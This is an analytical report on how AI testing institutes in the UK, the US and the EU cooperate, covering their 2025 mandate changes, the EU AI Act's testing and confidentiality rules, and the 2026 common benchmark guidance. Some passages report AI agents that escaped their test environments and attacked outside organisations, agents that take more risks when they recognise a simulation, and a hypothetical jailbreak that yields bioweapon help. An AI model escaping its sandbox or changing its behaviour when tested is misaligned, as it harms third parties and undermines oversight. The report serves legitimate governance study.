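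There is a good case for dividing the work instead. Kenya has Kiswahili speakers and knows how local mobile-money fraud works, while Singapore already had a testing platform. UK AISI says the institutes split the cybersecurity analysis to use their resources well. Having one institute run every language also makes the results easier to compare, as the gap between Singapore and South Korea shows. If eight institutes had each built their own environment, nobody could have told whether a low score in Telugu came from the language or the software.

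However, members can have more control without running everything themselves. Australia still had no institute, but it ran tests with help from the five outside research groups listed in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). At least one model in each strand was open-weight, so access to those models was not an obstacle. One institute could still run the main test while each participant reran a sample in its own language. Under that arrangement, the Kenyan graders who found tasks that had failed because of a missing file could have repaired the tasks and rerun them to see how the agent behaved.

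## New mandates and a new name, 2025

Between February and December 2025, the UK institute, the US institute and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names, but the changes that came with the new names differed. The British government removed one of its institute's fields of study and kept most of the rest. The American government gave its institute a duty to defend American interests abroad. The Network's members stopped describing their purpose in terms of risk.

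### The UK institute turns to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's 2023 founding paper for the institute had listed four areas for its early evaluations. The table compares them with Kyle's speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), the press release (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*) and the letter that Kyle (2025) sent to a parliamentary committee ten days later.

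| Area in the 2023 paper | Position in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse, including cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, persuasion and disinformation | Cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons stayed. Kyle added fraud and child sexual abuse but did not mention disinformation |
| Harm to society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and loss of trust in institutions | The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech |
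| Weak safeguards | Stayed |
| Loss of human control over AI | Missing from the press release, but present in the speech and the letter |

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", although the 2023 plan had included tests for biased answers. His claim could still be true if the institute had done little work on bias, and its 2024 reports with the US institute contain none. In his letter, Kyle left bias to other programmes in the same department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

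Loss of control remained a concern, although someone who read only the press release might have thought the institute had given up on that too. In Munich, Kyle called the prospect of losing control of highly capable AI "catastrophic", and the letter repeated that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals.

The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treats the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence, where the models' weaknesses could endanger national security. That is a fair concern about defence policy, but the partnership Kyle described was meant to assess what models can do in science, not to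 deploy them.

Kyle's promise to share test results mattered more for cooperation. He said the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and that it could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with "our allies". In 2023 the government had offered to share outcomes with countries where a model would be deployed, if it could do so safely, and to inform the public where appropriate. The new promise was firmer but covered fewer recipients, and Kyle did not say which countries counted as allies.

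Kyle assured companies that the tests were not a barrier to selling their models, which had been the institute's position since 2023. The announcement did not criticise other countries' rules.

### The US institute's new mission

In May 2025, the Trump administration was still planning to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute with largely the same responsibilities, including international work. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

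The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new mission. The institute would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, but it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits loss of control, harm to society, and a model's skill at developing other AI, the last of which the institute had tested in 2024. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to justify work on dangers that nobody has yet observed.

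Lutnick also told the institute to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, track the adoption of foreign models and assess the state of international competition.

The tone towards other governments changed most. In 2023 the department had told the institute to coordinate with similar bodies in allied countries, but now it told the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. Lutnick's statement does not mention the Network or any partner institute.

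American officials had worried about foreign rules before the Trump administration's mandate. When the Network first met in November 2024, NIST said the United States hoped the Network would prevent a "patchwork of global governance" that could hamper innovation. The Biden administration had wanted common methods partly for that reason, while Lutnick described foreign regulation as something the institute should resist.

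### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, turned these aims into recommendations for federal agencies. Several concerned the US institute:

- **Advanced models:** it should work with developers to evaluate risks to national security, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.
- **Chinese models:** it should study how closely they follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results where appropriate.
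- **Foreign AI in general:** it should examine the use of foreign systems in the United States, along with security weaknesses and hostile influence.
- **Intelligence:** it should work with the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and White House bodies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects that might affect national security.
- **Incidents:** it should help bring AI into the standards and methods of the teams that respond to cyberattacks.

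The law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the institute's evaluations could prompt other agencies to issue regulations. So although the institute is not a regulator, its work on foreign models could affect the companies that make them.

The intelligence task could make some partners more careful about what they share. The recommendation covers "foreign" projects, not only those of adversaries. A French tester might reasonably hesitate to discuss an unreleased model from Mistral, a leading French developer, with an American colleague whose institute helps gather intelligence on foreign AI. Nothing published shows that this has happened.

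The institute acted on the instructions about China. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites the institute's research on security vulnerabilities and its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May. Edwards reports that NIST also renegotiated earlier partnerships with American companies to fit the plan and Lutnick's directives before announcing the agreements of May 2026.

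The institute changed its name again in autumn 2026 because President Trump had ordered the use of "super intelligence" in official communications. According to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, the order kept the government's existing definition of AI, so the new term did not by itself change what the institute was supposed to test.

### San Diego and the Network's new name

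The US institute hosted the Network's members in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), reporters at MLex, saw a draft document that attributed the removal of "safety" from the name to a "re-focus" of priorities. The UK government's official announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also used the word "re-focus" but gave no reason for the change in priorities.

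The members' 2024 mission statement put research on risks and capabilities first. The December 2025 announcement described their purpose as building shared understanding and internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. It linked this work to public trust, adoption, jobs and business growth. It did not use the word "risk" or refer to foreign regulation.

The UK became Network Coordinator. The United States had been the first chair, but the announcement does not say what happened to that post. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, says the UK will lead work during the year to turn the San Diego discussions into detailed guidance. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives the coordinator authority over other members or a right to their results.

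The same month, the two governments gave different reasons for taking part, though both could support the same technical points. The British institute wrote about trust and confident adoption across borders. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the American institute wanted technical practices that would promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. NIST also noted that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected much of the American institute's own work.

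### Did the Network lose its purpose?

The dispute over the new names began with the US institute. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, argued that the government had turned from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. But a statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The institute's work in the following months supports both views. It kept finding serious flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, often with British testers, but later stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed.

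The Network's new name is open to a similar disagreement. Critics can argue that dropping "safety" narrowed the group's work to measurement. Defenders can reply that a technical remit kept the United States in the group and gave ten quite different governments something they could agree on.

The San Diego discussions offer some evidence for the critics. In 2024 the members had agreed that a comprehensive risk assessment should connect a model's capabilities to real-world harm. A year later, they left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how what a test measures could lead to harm. This moved the discussion away from what a dangerous result would look like, though it was not a complete retreat, because the question covered every kind of evaluation, including public benchmarks that were never meant to measure danger.

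The members' next steps were also mostly about method. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they met in Seoul in July, when they completed their first guidance document. They intended the document to help outside evaluators promote "trusted adoption". The report describes no new joint exercise by the whole Network, and only the Singaporean and South Korean institutes took part in the later comparison.

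However, the old Network had been a forum for methods too. Its pilot exercise used primary-school mathematics, and its members were never required to warn one another about a dangerous model. The renaming therefore removed a stated ambition more than a working function. Individual members also continued to study dangerous capabilities. For the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute wrote about which details of chemical, biological and cyber tests evaluators should withhold. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes both still have "safety" in their names.

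The American record fits the defenders' view fairly well. The United States missed the 2025 exercise on agents, but it hosted the San Diego meeting that December and was still a member in July 2026. A network devoted to measurement was easier to reconcile with Lutnick's mandate than one devoted to safety, and the first guidance document builds on NIST's work. But this evidence is circumstantial. No published document shows that the United States made the new name a condition of staying, and the name Axios reported in May 2025 suggests that American officials had no fixed objection to the word "safety".

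The new remit's effect on agreement is also easy to exaggerate, since all ten members had already endorsed a statement on risk assessment under the old name. The 2026 guidance differs from that statement by covering practical details such as model settings and scoring, where a shared rule can make two scores comparable.

On this evidence, the narrower remit probably helped keep the forum together but somewhat weakened its work on risk. It did not secure access to models. The US and UK governments both belonged to the Network when the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the UK institute early access in autumn 2026. The administration lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

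The American institute's technical remit did not keep politics out either. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, to bring its leadership closer to decisions on AI. If they move, the Americans who can approve an exchange with foreign testers may no longer work at a standards agency.

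### Members and outsiders

In July 2026 the Network had the same ten members as at its founding, and China and India had still not joined. Scientists from non-member governments attended the founding meeting in 2024, so a country can take part in discussions without joining.

India has the clearer connection because it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the members had planned, after San Diego, to meet again, compare lessons and agree on priorities. Hosting the summit did not make India a member, and the British report on the Seoul meeting five months later mentions no Indian role.

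China's membership in the Network would be hard to reconcile with American policy. The Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and NIST says the United States participates in the Network partly to counter authoritarian influence. The British and American statements about the Network between December 2025 and July 2026 do not mention China as a member, observer or partner. Chinese models are still part of the institutes' work. The US institute evaluates them as products of a competitor, and Kyle's instruction to test models from any country also covers them.

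## The EU's powers to test models and exchange results, 2024 to 2026

The Network's members limited their joint work to questions of measurement, but one member, the EU, was also preparing to enforce its AI Act. The Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand from developers what the British and American institutes have to request. It specifies fairly precisely what the office may obtain, but is much vaguer about what the office may then share with a foreign tester.

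### What developers must do and what the Commission can demand

The duty to test falls first on the developer. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the website RGPD, requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document the results. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce risks that may arise from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market before then, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

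The Commission's own powers began a year later. Four articles of the Act matter most for testing.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires developers to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

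Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to check compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to run the tests.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or have the developer withdraw it. A developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

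Article 101 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer risks this fine for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the underlying rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

EU legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amendments did not change the wording of these four articles, but they gave the AI Office stronger powers over some AI systems that developers build on their own models, presumably including many agents. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains new articles on daily penalties for companies that refuse an inspection or fail to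 answer a formal request for information about such systems.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the most detailed rules on access. The European Commission may ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It may ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, if that suits the evaluation's purpose. Testers working under voluntary arrangements rarely get this much access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the Commission's testers do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

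The same regulation lets the Commission take urgent measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look suggests that the developer has broken the law. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

Until 2 August, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their most advanced models, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. It can now require access, but in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where these fall short. That is sensible for the small AI Office, where 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140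 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It also means the office will still get much of its information from conversations with the companies it supervises.

### Whether a foreign test could count

Developers can show that they meet their duties under Article 55 by following the Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter sets three standards for evaluations, and the Network's exercises offer an example of each.

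Internal validity means that a result is correct for the conditions of the test and does not come from a fault in the method. Singapore's first mathematics score in the 2024 pilot lacked internal validity because two settings had lowered it by about six points. External validity means that a result is a reasonable guide to what the model will do outside the test. It is weakened when an agent recognises a simulation and takes risks it would otherwise avoid. Reproducibility means that another team can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Singapore and South Korea agreed on scenarios but built separate environments, and they found that reproducibility is difficult even for willing partners.

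The code also asks developers to use independent evaluators alongside their own staff. Developers can skip this if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for suitable evaluators and found none. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and they must commit to protecting commercial secrets.

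The UK institute could meet these conditions, so a developer could probably offer a British test as part of its evidence. Relying on that test alone would be risky, because the institute may have much less time with a model than the 20 business days in the code. The institute also does not focus on bias, although the Commission's list of systemic risks includes threats to fundamental rights.

The Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough. Under *Article 55*, developers who neither follow the code nor comply with a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not oblige the AI Office to accept an institute's result on a general-purpose model.

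A foreign institute could also try to help as an outside expert appointed under Article 92, but the implementing regulation makes this awkward. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. The UK institute has access agreements with most of the companies whose models it would test. These agreements wouldn't automatically disqualify it, because the Commission only has to take them into account, and an agreement to test a model for free is quite different from a paid contract. But the developer could object, and the institute's staff would have to keep what they learned confidential, so they couldn't freely share it with the UK government.

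### Who may receive confidential findings

Osborne Clarke's text of Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests when they handle information obtained in applying the Act. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it.

Paragraph 5 deals with other countries. It allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with foreign partners on four conditions:

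- The exchange is necessary.
- It complies with relevant international and trade agreements.
- The recipient is one of the "regulatory authorities of third countries".
- The two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

The British and American institutes could meet the last condition by negotiating such an arrangement. The third condition is a problem for them because neither is a regulator and the Act does not define "regulatory authority".

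On a narrow reading, the term covers only bodies that make or enforce rules. The wording favours this reading, since Article 2 uses the broader phrase "public authorities in a third country" and the legislators presumably chose "regulatory" here deliberately. The preamble does not support a broader reading that would include the institutes either. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, on confidentiality, mentions cooperation between authorities at "Union and national level" but not between the EU and other countries.

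A broader reading would rely on the rule's purpose, which is to limit sharing to public bodies that can keep information secret. The UK institute is part of a government department that prepares legislation, and the US institute is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. The EU could therefore make its arrangement with each department and treat the institute as part of it. But this argument would also cover almost any public laboratory, since most belong to a department with some regulatory power. The narrow reading seems more likely to survive a legal challenge, and a cautious official would probably follow it until a court or the legislators settle the matter.

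The Commission signed an arrangement in May 2024 with Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, according to *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The arrangement supports the enforcement of both sides' laws on online platforms through joint training, expert discussions and studies. Ofcom is the British body most likely to qualify for the Commission's findings, since it would easily count as a regulatory authority under Article 78. But the AI Security Institute is best able to use them, because its job is to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

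Paragraph 4 of the same article preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". An official who learned of an urgent danger might rely on this to alert London or Washington. However, the paragraph creates no new rights, and "cross-border" may refer only to borders within the EU.

None of this affects non-confidential material, such as testing software, general methods and published results. A developer could presumably agree to let the Commission share its information. Paragraph 5 does not prevent a foreign institute from sending findings to the Commission, but the laws of the institute's country and its agreements with developers are obstacles.

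Some critics think the Act protects secrets too well. One argued on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that companies can often block or delay access to information just by claiming it is confidential, and that the Act had no built-in way to resolve such disputes. The 2026 implementing regulation partly addresses this problem. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can make a company justify its claim for each document, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company does not reply. A developer that withholds its source code from an evaluation also risks a fine. These rules help the Commission see a company's secrets and use them in its own case, but they do not help testers in other countries.

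### The arrangement with Singapore

The AI Office began working with Singapore's AI Safety Institute under an administrative arrangement of November 2024. According to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*, the arrangement covers exchanges of information and good practice, joint testing, tools and benchmarks, standards, and research. The two sides also planned to discuss future trends in AI.

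The announcement includes joint testing, which makes it more ambitious than the AI Office's dialogue with the US institute, which had covered watermarking and weather models that summer. The announcement gives no schedule, list of models or terms for confidential findings. Both bodies have since taken part in the Network's exercise on agents, but that was not bilateral.

The Commission's services signed the arrangement with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, not with the institute. This may matter if the two sides ever add a confidentiality arrangement, because a ministry would probably fit the term "regulatory authority" better than a research institute would.

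The AI Office's relationship with the UK institute was looser. Niestadt describes EU–UK digital cooperation as mostly dialogue, information exchange and joint work in international forums. On AI, she mentions shared approaches to measuring advanced capabilities but does not mention any exchange of test results.

### Four levels of cooperation

The most systematic proposal for how the AI Office and the UK institute should work together is an Oxford brief from March 2025. In it, Thurnherr and colleagues argue that the two bodies should choose one of four levels of engagement for each task.

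| Level | What the two bodies do | When it is suitable | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Work on a common problem together | The material is not sensitive, and the task is urgent or too large for one body | Joint tests of released models, recognising each other's results, researchers who rotate between the two offices |
| Coordination | Adapt their separate work so that it fits together | Security risks are low, and one body has skills that the other lacks | Deciding who evaluates which systems, reporting results in a consistent way |
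| Communication | Inform each other without expecting the other to change its plans | Both benefit from shared evidence, and it is not very sensitive | Sharing incident reports, risk estimates and testing tools |
| Separation | Work alone | The information is secret, priorities differ, or cooperation costs more than it is worth | Pre-release tests on national security threats, each side's own limits on acceptable risk |

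Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a division of labour at the second level. The UK institute would lead research on new testing methods, including work on chemical and biological dangers that could also help the AI Office. The office would focus on standardising evaluations and supporting private evaluators. They recommend starting with a memorandum of understanding, and warn that specialisation only works if each side can use what the other produces.

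The framework is useful because it allows partial cooperation. Two bodies can agree on how to report a score without sharing their transcripts. Its weakness is that it allows even simple communication only when the information has low sensitivity, so a highly sensitive finding that the other side urgently needs would fall under separation. The brief also predates the AI Office's power to impose fines, which made sharing information with the office riskier for developers.

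### A serious weakness in an unreleased model

Suppose the UK institute is testing an American model before release and finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer plans to sell the model in Europe. The institute tells the developer, and then must decide what it can tell the AI Office.

| What the institute might pass on | What it would need | How the AI Office could use it |
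|---|---|---|
| A warning that a certain type of attack works on current models, with no names | Probably no consent, if nobody could identify the developer | Add the attack to its own tests |
| The name of the model and the seriousness of the weakness | The developer's consent, or an access agreement that permits it | Question the developer about its safeguards |
| The full report, with prompts and transcripts | Consent and secure handling on both sides | Check the finding and plan an evaluation |

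Under the Oxford framework, the first could count as communication, and the other two would probably count as separation. The first is also the least useful to a regulator because it doesn't identify the company with the problem.

The AI Office might still get the UK institute's report from the developer. Once the model is on the European market, the Commission can ask the developer for its records of adversarial testing and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This could well include a report that the institute gave the developer months earlier. A company that accepts British testing may therefore be creating evidence that the Commission can demand later, even if British officials never contact the Commission.

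Access as deep as OpenAI gave the UK institute in 2025 could produce many reports of weaknesses that the AI Office could ask for. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be €600 million, so its lawyers might reasonably advise it to offer only the finished model, answer narrow questions and ask for findings by telephone. The institute would then find fewer weaknesses, the developer would fix fewer of them, and the AI Office would have less to ask for. If the company treated all government testers the same way, the US institute's testing would suffer too.

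The regulator can fairly reply that Europeans will use the model, and that an authority that cannot see such findings has to rely on the developer's own account of its safety. A developer that repairs the weakness promptly is also less likely to face the maximum fine, since the Commission must take its commitments into account when it sets the amount. And a British report could not lead directly to an order to reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 allows such an order only after an evaluation under Article 92, so the AI Office would first have to test the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The report would mainly help the Office's small team decide where to look.

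Both sides have a point, and the disagreement is partly about timing. Software security researchers often give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they tell anyone else. Testers and developers could put a similar term in their access agreements, with the tester telling the regulator when the period ends. Some repairs take only a day, as OpenAI's to ChatGPT Agent did, so a delay of a few weeks would often do the public little harm. If a repair would take months, the developer could delay the release, or the tester could tell the regulator sooner. The developer would still have to agree to such a term, and developers with much to hide would be the least likely to do so.

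### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of the Commission's powers involved AI agents that had escaped their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and attacked three organisations. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public.

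Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This was its first regulatory move under the new powers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the escapes. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October, and that the AI Office followed the panel's advice. The Office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A regulator's file may therefore already include a developer's work with voluntary testers.

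The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although press reports called this an investigation. Its implementing regulation allows it to request information and evaluate models before opening them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg also warned that the cases could increase tension with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

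Two developers reported embarrassing incidents early and both faced possible proceedings five months later, which could discourage openness. However, the Act obliges developers to report serious incidents, so the two may have had less choice about reporting than a firm has about opening its unreleased model to the UK institute. Punishing a company for an incident would also differ from punishing it for reporting one, though company boards might not distinguish between the two.

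### The dispute over the research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. Under Article 2(8), it does not cover research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Punto Informatico reported that some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no power over a model still being tested.

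A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This rule is hard to find in the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into a company's server affects that company, but nobody has supplied the company with a model.

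The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might help the Commission. A planned trial with real customers would clearly fall outside the exemption. An accidental escape fits that description less well, because the developer meant to keep the test in a closed environment. The Commission could argue that a test connected to the live internet was never in a closed environment.

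The argument that the company failed to assess risks during internal research looks stronger. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as such a failure. Article 55 supports this, since it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If the model was already on sale, the exemption would not protect the company. If the company released it later, the Commission could argue that the duty to assess risks also covered the earlier tests. The argument is weakest for a model that the company never released in Europe.

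According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can come under the rules when it uses a model internally for processes that are essential to a service it sells, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products might therefore have obligations before any customer sees that model. But using a model at work differs from testing it, and the companies will presumably say that the agents escaped during tests.

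The timing also makes fines uncertain. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could fine them only from August 2026, after both companies had disclosed the incidents. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for anything they did before August 2026. The Commission might respond that a failure to assess risks properly continued after that date.

If the lawyers' view of the exemption prevails, the AI Office will have little legal power over a model before its release, when safeguards are easiest to change. Until release, it would depend on what developers and voluntary testers chose to tell it, and the British and American institutes would often have the best evidence. If the Commission's broader view prevails, the office could act earlier, but developers would have more reason to be careful about what they show any government's testers.

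## The common testing guidance of 2026

Governments can share methods more easily than confidential findings. In July 2026, the Network's members completed a common, voluntary guide to one kind of test. They had begun looking for points of agreement in San Diego seven months earlier. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models.

### From San Diego to Seoul

After the San Diego meeting, the US institute was the first to publish detailed advice. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software or another language model grades the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on the institute's work with American companies and has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.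 NIST invited comments until 31 March.

DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a cybersecurity news site, gives two examples of the draft's advice. Testers can put "canary strings", unique sequences of characters, into their question sets and later check whether a model was trained on them. They can also give every agent the same budget, such as 500,000 weighted tokens, so that none scores higher just by using more computing power.

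Two weeks after the American draft, the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in a blog post by the AI Security Institute. The table compares the points of agreement with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the members completed in Seoul.

| Agreed in February | Advice in the July guidance |
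|---|---|
| Set clear objectives | Steps for defining what to measure and choosing a benchmark |
| Be open about methods, so that others can repeat the test | Lists of the settings, software versions and logs to keep |
| Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use | Detailed advice on prompts and settings |
| Check quality even when resources are short | Common faults and how to find them |
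| Make results robust and relevant to the real world | Margins of error and realistic test conditions |
| Report each evaluation separately | No specific advice |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | No specific advice |
| Consider different languages and cultures | No specific advice |

The last gap is surprising, because the members had tested models in up to ten languages in two of their three exercises and learned a good deal about what goes wrong. The two gaps on reporting are easier to explain, since the members excluded the interpretation of results from the guidance.

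The members based their three principles for designing a test on the American draft and refer readers to it at almost every step. Their main addition is more detail on capability elicitation, some of it from the UK institute's published protocol. The guidance still cites the January draft, so the two texts could no longer match if NIST revises the draft in response to the comments.

### Deciding what to measure

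The members advise evaluators to decide why they are testing before they develop or run any tests, and to include the reason in their report. Evaluators might want to compare several models' capabilities or assess the risk that criminals will use a model for cyberattacks, and these aims call for different tests.

The next step is to define the "measurement construct", the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. "Good at science" is too vague. "Able to answer graduate-level science questions" is better, but the evaluator should still specify which subjects the test covers and whether it mixes several skills. If a chemistry question also requires difficult arithmetic, the evaluator can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model failed at the chemistry or the arithmetic.

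Only then do evaluators look for a benchmark. The members recommend surveying the public ones and checking several things about each candidate:

- **Content:** whether the questions measure the chosen ability, which evaluators should check by reading some of them.
- **Difficulty:** whether the benchmark is too easy or too hard to separate the models.
- **Comparison:** whether there is a reliable human score or other baseline. Without one, a reader can't tell whether 10% is a strong result or a weak one.
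- **Size and variety:** whether there are enough different questions to support a general conclusion.
- **Contamination:** whether the models may have seen the questions or answers in training.
- **Cost:** how much computing power and staff time the test needs.

Evaluators should also decide deliberately whether to automate the grading. The members warn that automation favours abilities a machine can easily score, so evaluators may end up measuring those instead of the ability they care about. If evaluators use an automated judge, people should grade a representative sample of the same answers. In the Network's own exercises, automated judges missed many answers that human graders considered unsafe.

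### Same scoring, different prompts

The evaluation protocol is the full procedure for a test. It covers which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. The members want protocols to allow meaningful comparisons, reflect the conditions in which people will use the model, and control costs.

For comparisons, the guidance distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator scores them. The scoring should always be the same. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, and three institutes run the same test, with five tries per question, but score it differently. The first institute reports the average, 30%. The second counts a question as solved if at least one of the five answers is correct, and reports about 83%. The third requires at least three correct answers and reports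 about 16%.

Whether to give every model the same prompts depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that plans to use one fixed set of instructions should test every model with those instructions. But an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do may need to word the task differently for each. If a model misreads a prompt, its score is weak evidence of how it would do with a clearer one.

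This freedom can make comparisons between models unfair. If testers spend a week improving the prompts for one model and an afternoon on those for another, the first may score higher only because of the extra work. In the pilot exercise, one model's scores varied by almost ten points between institutes that used different prompts. The members ask evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This would let a careful reader notice unequal effort, but the guidance doesn't set a common limit on how much work to put into each model.

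### Eliciting a model's abilities

Capability elicitation is a series of experiments. Evaluators change the prompt or a setting, see what happens, and keep what works. The members mention several settings that deserve attention:

- **Temperature:** the evaluator should justify the choice. Even at zero, where a model should always pick the likeliest next word, its answers can vary, for example because of how the provider groups requests.
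- **Reasoning effort:** a model that reasons for longer usually does better but costs more to run.
- **Provider:** two companies may run the same model with different limits on the length of text or different levels of numerical precision.
- **Safeguards:** evaluators should state whether these were on or off, and describe any attempts to get past them.

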